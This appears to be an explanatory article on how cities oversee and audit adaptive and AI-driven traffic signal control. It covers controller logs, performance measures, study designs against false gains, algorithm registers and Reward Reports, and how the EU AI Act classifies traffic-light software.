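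Cities can measure risky behaviour sooner than changes in crash rates. Kelowna reports that red-light running fell by 38 percent on its adaptive corridors after the system started. That is encouraging, since running a red light can cause severe crashes. But the number of drivers who run a light also depends on how many reach it as it changes, and better coordination means fewer do. Coordination may also let traffic move faster, which makes any crash worse.

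The figures are firmer for one of the fixed limits, the length of the yellow light. FHWA credits well-timed yellow lights with cutting red-light running by 36 to 50 percent, total crashes by 8 to 14 percent and injury crashes by 12 percent. Because an adaptive system isn't allowed to vary the yellow interval from cycle to cycle, these reductions are evidence for the limit and not for adaptive control.

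### Approval beforehand, oversight afterwards

Google's Green Light can't change a signal unless an engineer agrees, and engineers in Greater Manchester often rejected its suggestions. Transport for Greater Manchester explained in a statement to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that its engineers had deliberately timed many signals to favour bus routes or to discourage commuters from cutting through residential areas. Green Light's suggestions are meant only to reduce the number of times cars stop, so they were often no use at those junctions.

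David Atkin, who works for the same authority, was more positive in a quotation published by Google, crediting Green Light with finding opportunities "where we previously had no visibility" in a city with 2,400 signals. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because driving data can show where cars stop a lot, but only someone who knows the area can tell whether the city intended that. Google had picked test junctions without bus lanes, cycle lanes or busy pedestrian crossings, where this kind of disagreement should be less common.

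A city that approves signal changes beforehand still has to check the results. Seattle's engineers accepted one Green Light change and later reversed it because it "did not result in a net benefit", a spokesperson told Scientific American.

Adaptive control changes signal timings too often for people to approve each change. SCOOT makes about 6,000 split decisions an hour across 50 junctions, and an engineer who spent five minutes on each would need 500 hours to review them. People can approve the limits, the target and the fallback plan in advance, but they can judge individual decisions only afterwards, and mostly in bulk.

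One of the main attractions of these systems is that they reduce operators' work. Watts hoped that AI would eventually make the road network "less reliant on human intervention". The time saved is especially useful to a small team, and could go into inspecting junctions that nobody has visited for years. But it could also mean that people approve plans without reading them. Where Traffic-R1 drafts the daily plans, staff time fell to a little over half an hour a day for ten junctions, or about three minutes each. That may be enough if the drafts are good, but staff time would also fall if reviewers had stopped looking. A city could find out by recording how often reviewers reject a plan, and by occasionally giving them one with a known fault without telling them.

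Cities can also gradually lose the skills needed to oversee these systems. National Academies Press found that adaptive systems still need engineers to adjust their settings as needs change, and that many agencies lacked people who could do it. Manchester's engineers could reject Google's suggestions because they knew why each signal ran the way it did. If a system retimes the same junctions for ten years and the engineers who set the original priorities retire, their successors may not know that a long red was there to keep traffic off a residential street.

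## How cities audit signal control

An audit of a traffic signal can check whether the equipment works, whether the measure the city chose has improved, and whether that was the right measure. Each check needs its own evidence, because a junction can have detectors that work perfectly and falling vehicle delay while pedestrians wait far longer than anyone intended. Cities have good tools for checking equipment, and they can measure improvement well if they plan the comparison before the new timing starts. Checking the choice of measure is harder because much of the evidence has to come from outside the controller.

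### From controller log to indicator

Modern controllers can log every event at a junction, such as a light changing or a car crossing a detector. FHWA's *A Methodology and Case Study* calls these records high-resolution data. Software turns them into signal performance measures, which indicate how well a signal is working. According to the National Academies, controllers have recorded such events since the 1970s, but analysis of the records only attracted attention in the early 2000s, when researchers at Texas A&M, Purdue and the University of Minnesota took it up separately.

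Shared codes let one program read logs from different manufacturers' controllers. *Indiana Traffic Signal Hi Resolution Data Logger Enumerations* (Sturdevant, Overman and colleagues, 2012) defines a code for each kind of event and specifies times to the nearest tenth of a second. The log below is invented but uses these codes. Detector 7 is 400 feet before the main street's stop line, about 8 seconds' drive away.

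| Time | Code | Phase or detector | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00:04.0 | 1 | 2 | Main street gets green |
| 08:00:10.2 | 90 | 4 | Someone presses the button to cross the main street |
| 08:00:10.2 | 45 | 4 | Controller registers the request |
| 08:00:16.0 | 82 | 7 | Car reaches detector 7 |
| 08:00:31.5 | 82 | 7 | Car reaches detector 7 |
| 08:00:41.0 | 90 | 4 | Someone presses the button again |
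| 08:00:52.0 | 82 | 7 | Car reaches detector 7 |
| 08:00:58.0 | 8 | 2 | Main street gets yellow |
| 08:01:03.0 | 21 | 4 | Walk signal appears |
| 08:01:09.5 | 82 | 7 | Car reaches detector 7 |

The time from the first button press to the walk signal is 52.8 seconds, from 08:00:10.2 to 08:01:03.0. A program that measured from the latest press would get 22.0 seconds. A progress report from the Transportation Pooled Fund, through which US states pay for joint research, lists as a known issue the way controllers report codes 45 and 90 after several presses. An engineer should therefore check how each make of controller reports repeated presses before comparing junctions.

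The log also records only one wait, however many people are at the kerb, and none for anyone who crosses without pressing the button. Where pedestrian recall is on, the controller doesn't log code 45, so this method can't measure waits there.

Arrivals on green is the share of vehicles that reach the stop line while their light is green. Adding 8 seconds to each detector time puts the four cars at the stop line at 08:00:24, 08:00:39.5, 08:01:00 and 08:01:17.5. The first two arrive on green, so the share is 50 percent. Without the 8 seconds, the third car would also count and the share would be 75 percent. A real analysis uses hundreds of cars. A low share at a coordinated signal often means the offset is wrong.

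A split failure is a green that ends before the queue has cleared. To find one, the software measures how long the detector at the stop line was covered during the green and during the first 5 seconds of red. If it was covered for more than 80 percent of both periods, the green was probably too short. For example, a detector covered for 18 seconds of a 20-second green and 4.5 of the first 5 seconds of red was covered for 90 percent of each. The software checks the red as well because a steady stream of cars can keep the detector covered for most of the green without leaving anyone behind.

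### Checking the detectors first

Faulty detectors can make these indicators badly wrong. A stop-line detector that is stuck on produces a split failure in every cycle, while a dead one produces none, so the junction appears to run perfectly. The National Academies' *Performance-Based Management of Traffic Signals* therefore calls for agencies to check that the system reports accurate information as they set it up. Its examples include comparing each detector's count with its historical average to flag statistically unlikely readings, and the alerts that Utah's transport department uses.

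Seattle tried a cloud-based version of this kind of audit in its University District and found that it helped engineers detect malfunctions without extensive fieldwork. The city calls the pilot a success, but wider use depends on funding.

Data from connected vehicles, which report their own positions, provide an independent check. The Transportation Pooled Fund team has used them to estimate split failures, arrivals on green and travel times without detectors in the road. Each position is accurate to about 3 metres, and US vehicles generate over 500 billion position records a month. The data don't include pedestrians, and the standard reports contain little about them. The Georgia Department of Transportation's *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures Reporting Details* (2022) has 17 chapters, one of which is specifically about pedestrians.

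### Improvements that would have happened anyway

Suppose a city retimes the signals on a road in May and compares July with March. Average delay has fallen from 40 to 34 seconds, or 15 percent, but schools are closed in July. On a similar road that kept its old timing, delay fell from 50 to 42.5 seconds, also 15 percent, so the retiming probably had no effect on delay.

Picking the worst junctions also produces a false gain. Suppose the usual delays at a city's 200 junctions average 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and luck in any one month (a burst pipe, a run of wet evenings) adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The 20 junctions with the longest delays in a given month will average about 60 seconds. Some of these usually have long delays, but others just had a bad month. The following month, the same 20 will average about 56 seconds, a fall of 7 percent,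 even if the city changes nothing.

Boston's Green Light results may include some of this effect, since the City of Boston describes the programme as making recommendations for junctions with "congestion hotspots". The work also helped engineers check that control boxes, cables and loop sensors were working, so repairs could account for part of the improvement. A fairer test would be to list the 40 worst junctions, retime 20 of them chosen at random, and compare the two groups afterwards. Both groups would then have about the same share of junctions that made the list by chance.

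| Design | What it handles well | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Slow changes in traffic, if the study lasts a year or more | Season, roadworks, and junctions chosen in a bad month |
| Switching the system on and off | Season and growth, which affect both conditions alike | Drivers take longer than a day to change their routes |
| Comparison corridor | Citywide trends and fuel prices | Local events on one road, or drivers moving between the two |

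Switching by day works well when the new software can hand control back overnight, when there are no queues. If the system runs on alternate weekdays, it is on for Monday, Wednesday and Friday one week and Tuesday and Thursday the next, so after two weeks each weekday has been tested with the system on and off. The design can't detect induced demand, because people don't make long-term decisions, such as buying a car, in response to a system that runs only every other weekday. To measure longer-term effects, a city also needs a comparison corridor, with traffic counts on parallel streets.

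### A six-week model

Zou and colleagues' street test of Traffic-R1, which alternated weekly between the system and manual control, is a good model for scheduling an audit. Its reporting is a weaker model because the paper omits the variation from evening to evening.

The average queue was 3.2 lower under the new system, over at most 15 evenings for each method. If the standard deviation between evenings is 3, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.1, and a gap of 3.2 would be fairly convincing. If it is 6, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.2, and the result could easily be luck. The real uncertainty is probably larger than this rough calculation suggests, because evenings in the same week share weather and events. Publishing the 30 daily averages would let anyone check how much the queues varied.

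A city copying the Traffic-R1 test should add an evaluator who doesn't work for the developer. It should also choose the main measure before looking at the data, so that no one can pick the most favourable result afterwards. And it should count pedestrians, which the Traffic-R1 test didn't do.

### Measures from outside the controller

An audit that uses the controller's own measure can't reveal what the measure omits. The simulated Manchester controller almost never showed a walk signal, but an audit of vehicle waits would have given it the highest rating. More data on vehicle waits wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the measure doesn't include pedestrians' waits.

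The same problem arises when an audit uses a different measure but takes its data from the controller's sensors, because anything the sensors fail to detect is missing from the audit too. In its guidance on validating adaptive systems, FHWA deliberately leaves out measures specific to a particular system's calculations. Its candidate measures for smooth flow include travel time, stops per mile and the share of arrivals on green, which anyone can define and measure without the vendor's help.

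These are still mostly measures for drivers, so a city has to decide what else matters on each street. The National Academies suggest an agency might look at how well traffic flows from one signal to the next on a main road, and at pedestrian delay on a local street. Counting red-light running is useful on both, and one of the National Academies' examples compares counts from before and after a change of splits. Two people with a stopwatch can record in an afternoon how long pedestrians wait, including those who don't press the button.

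Cities learn of some harms only because people complain. On Mercer Street, pedestrians reported long waits within days, but the city's evaluation didn't measure those waits. Complaints arrive quickly and need no sensors, but they come from people with the time and confidence to make them. An advisory board of pedestrians, cyclists or bus passengers can raise problems more steadily, provided it sees the proposed measures before the contract is signed. If the board sees only the finished evaluation, it can object to the results but can't recover data that nobody collected.

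Seattle also reviews new street technology for its effect on privacy. According to the Seattle Department of Transportation's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025), every system in the University District pilot went through a privacy impact assessment and a review under the city's Surveillance Ordinance. The department says it anonymises all the data and uses them only for operations and safety. These reviews cover what cameras record and who may see it, so a signal could pass both and still be timed for the wrong goal. But they show that a city can require a public explanation before it switches a system on, and the same form could include a question about what the software optimises.

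### Registers, fact sheets and Reward Reports

A public algorithm register lists and describes the automated systems a government uses. San José's register includes software that predicts when a bus will reach a signal and requests priority for it. The Netherlands opened a national register in 2022 that takes entries from municipalities, which run many of the country's urban signals. In the United Kingdom, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but not for the local authorities that run most traffic lights. A British council could therefore adopt a learned controller without publishing a record of it.

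Registers help residents find out that a system exists. But if an entry describes the aim only as "improving traffic flow", residents can't tell whether a pedestrian's wait counts. A useful entry for a signal would include the reward formula, the limits on waiting, the sensors and the name of someone who can change them.

Vendors hold much of that information. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies started by San José, publishes a fact sheet for vendors to fill in that covers topics such as training data, performance and the conditions in which a system works poorly. A city has the most power to insist on a completed fact sheet before it buys the system. However, the fact sheet is the vendor's own account of the product at the time of sale, and it may soon be out of date if the vendor retrains the controller every few months.

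*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a kind of document for systems that keep changing, which developers update throughout a system's life. A Reward Report records what the system optimises and why, who has a say in that choice, what side effects the designers expect and how they will look for them, and what has changed since the last version. One of the paper's worked examples is about traffic control.

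For a signal, the first version of the document might state that the reward covers vehicle delay only, that a mask should keep pedestrian waits under 90 seconds, and that the city will revisit the reward if more than 5 percent of waits exceed that limit. If the signal fails that test, the next version records the new reward and the reason for it. An engineer who arrives ten years later could also use the document to find out why a residential street has such a long red. Writing the document forces someone to record what the reward omits while the reward is still easy to change. It doesn't guarantee a good choice of reward, and a busy team may stop updating it.

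### Road traffic under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI. Suppliers have to document these systems, control the quality of the training data, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after the sale. One high-risk category is AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Software that directly controls the lights probably falls into this category, but this isn't settled.

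The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights in response as an example of a high-risk system. They also list a control system that communicates with road users and gives some of them priority, because a malfunction could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances or lead to crashes. The guidelines do not treat a platform as high-risk if it only analyses traffic and doesn't directly trigger changes. On that reading, Green Light's suggestions to engineers are not high-risk, but VivaCity's learned policy would be if a critical operator in the EU used it.

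A vendor could use the same draft to argue the opposite. The draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, and under it, regulators should consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. A learned policy is meant to cut delay, and the roadside controller and conflict monitor already prevent conflicting greens.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, partly supports each side. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or service efficiency no longer counts as a safety component. But a system does count, whatever its purpose, if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A conflict monitor can't stop a policy from trapping an ambulance in a queue, so the vendor's argument seems the weaker of the two.

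The draft guidelines predate these amendments and aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026). The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

It is also unclear whether older adaptive systems count as AI. A system that doesn't learn might still count, because the amended Act's codes for the bodies that assess AI include systems "based on search and optimisation". This matters for a scheduler like Surtrac, and perhaps for SCOOT.

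For signal software to count as high-risk under the draft, the road authority or operator using it must also be a "critical entity", meaning one that a member state has identified as essential under a separate directive. The operator doesn't have to disclose that status to its supplier, so residents may be unable to find out whether the rules apply to their own junction.

The dates now in force are:

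- **2 December 2027** for high-risk systems in the Act's list of uses, which includes road traffic.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
- **2 August 2030** for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the rules began. A significant change in design brings the duties forward.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to missing technical standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

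Even when the Act's duties apply, they mainly concern safety, so a signal that made pedestrians wait too long could still comply fully. The Act requires many public bodies to assess how high-risk AI will affect fundamental rights before they use it, but it exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, including road traffic. Suppliers must also register these systems nationally instead of in the EU's database.

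### An audit of one junction

Suppose a learned policy has controlled the signals at a junction on a 60-foot main street for six months. For the last eight weeks, the city has alternated it daily with actuated control. The council approved the thresholds below before the test began. The figures are invented, and the waiting figures are for days when the policy was running.

| Check | Threshold | Result | Who can act |
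|---|---|---|---|
| Detector counts, against the average for the same weekday | Within 40% | One left-turn loop is 70% low | Maintenance crew |
| Vehicle delay, from connected vehicles | At least 5% below actuated control | 8% below | Signal engineer, who can restore actuated control |
| Wait from button press to walk signal | No more than 5% over 90 seconds | 14% over | Signal engineer, who can tighten the mask |
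| People crossing without a button press, from a two-hour count | Under 25% | 40% | Signal engineer, who can turn on recall |
| Longest red on the side street | 120 seconds | 105 seconds | Signal engineer |
| Fire engines' delay at the junction, from vehicle tracking | 10 seconds on average | 6 seconds | Fire department and signal engineer |
| Traffic on the nearest residential street, against a similar street elsewhere | Less than 5% growth | 9% growth | Council |

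The crew repairs the loop detector first, because the policy barely registers cars waiting to turn left and may be leaving them on red. All the other results were also collected while the detector was faulty, so the engineer repeats the test for two weeks after the repair.

If pedestrians still wait too long, the engineer can make the mask force a walk phase earlier, or turn on recall, which would also help people who don't press the button. Either change takes green time from drivers. If the saving in vehicle delay drops from 8 percent to 6, the junction meets both thresholds. If it drops to 3 percent, no setting meets both, and the council has to relax one of them or go back to actuated control.

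The growth in traffic on the residential street needs more evidence, because eight weeks of counts on one street could mislead. If it persists, the engineer can lengthen the red light where drivers turn off the main road, and the council can narrow the street or close one end. None of these changes would increase the policy's reward.

Tightening an action mask takes an afternoon, but changing the reward means retraining the policy. If only the vendor can retrain it, the city needs a contract that requires the vendor to do so when the junction fails a threshold, and that specifies who pays.
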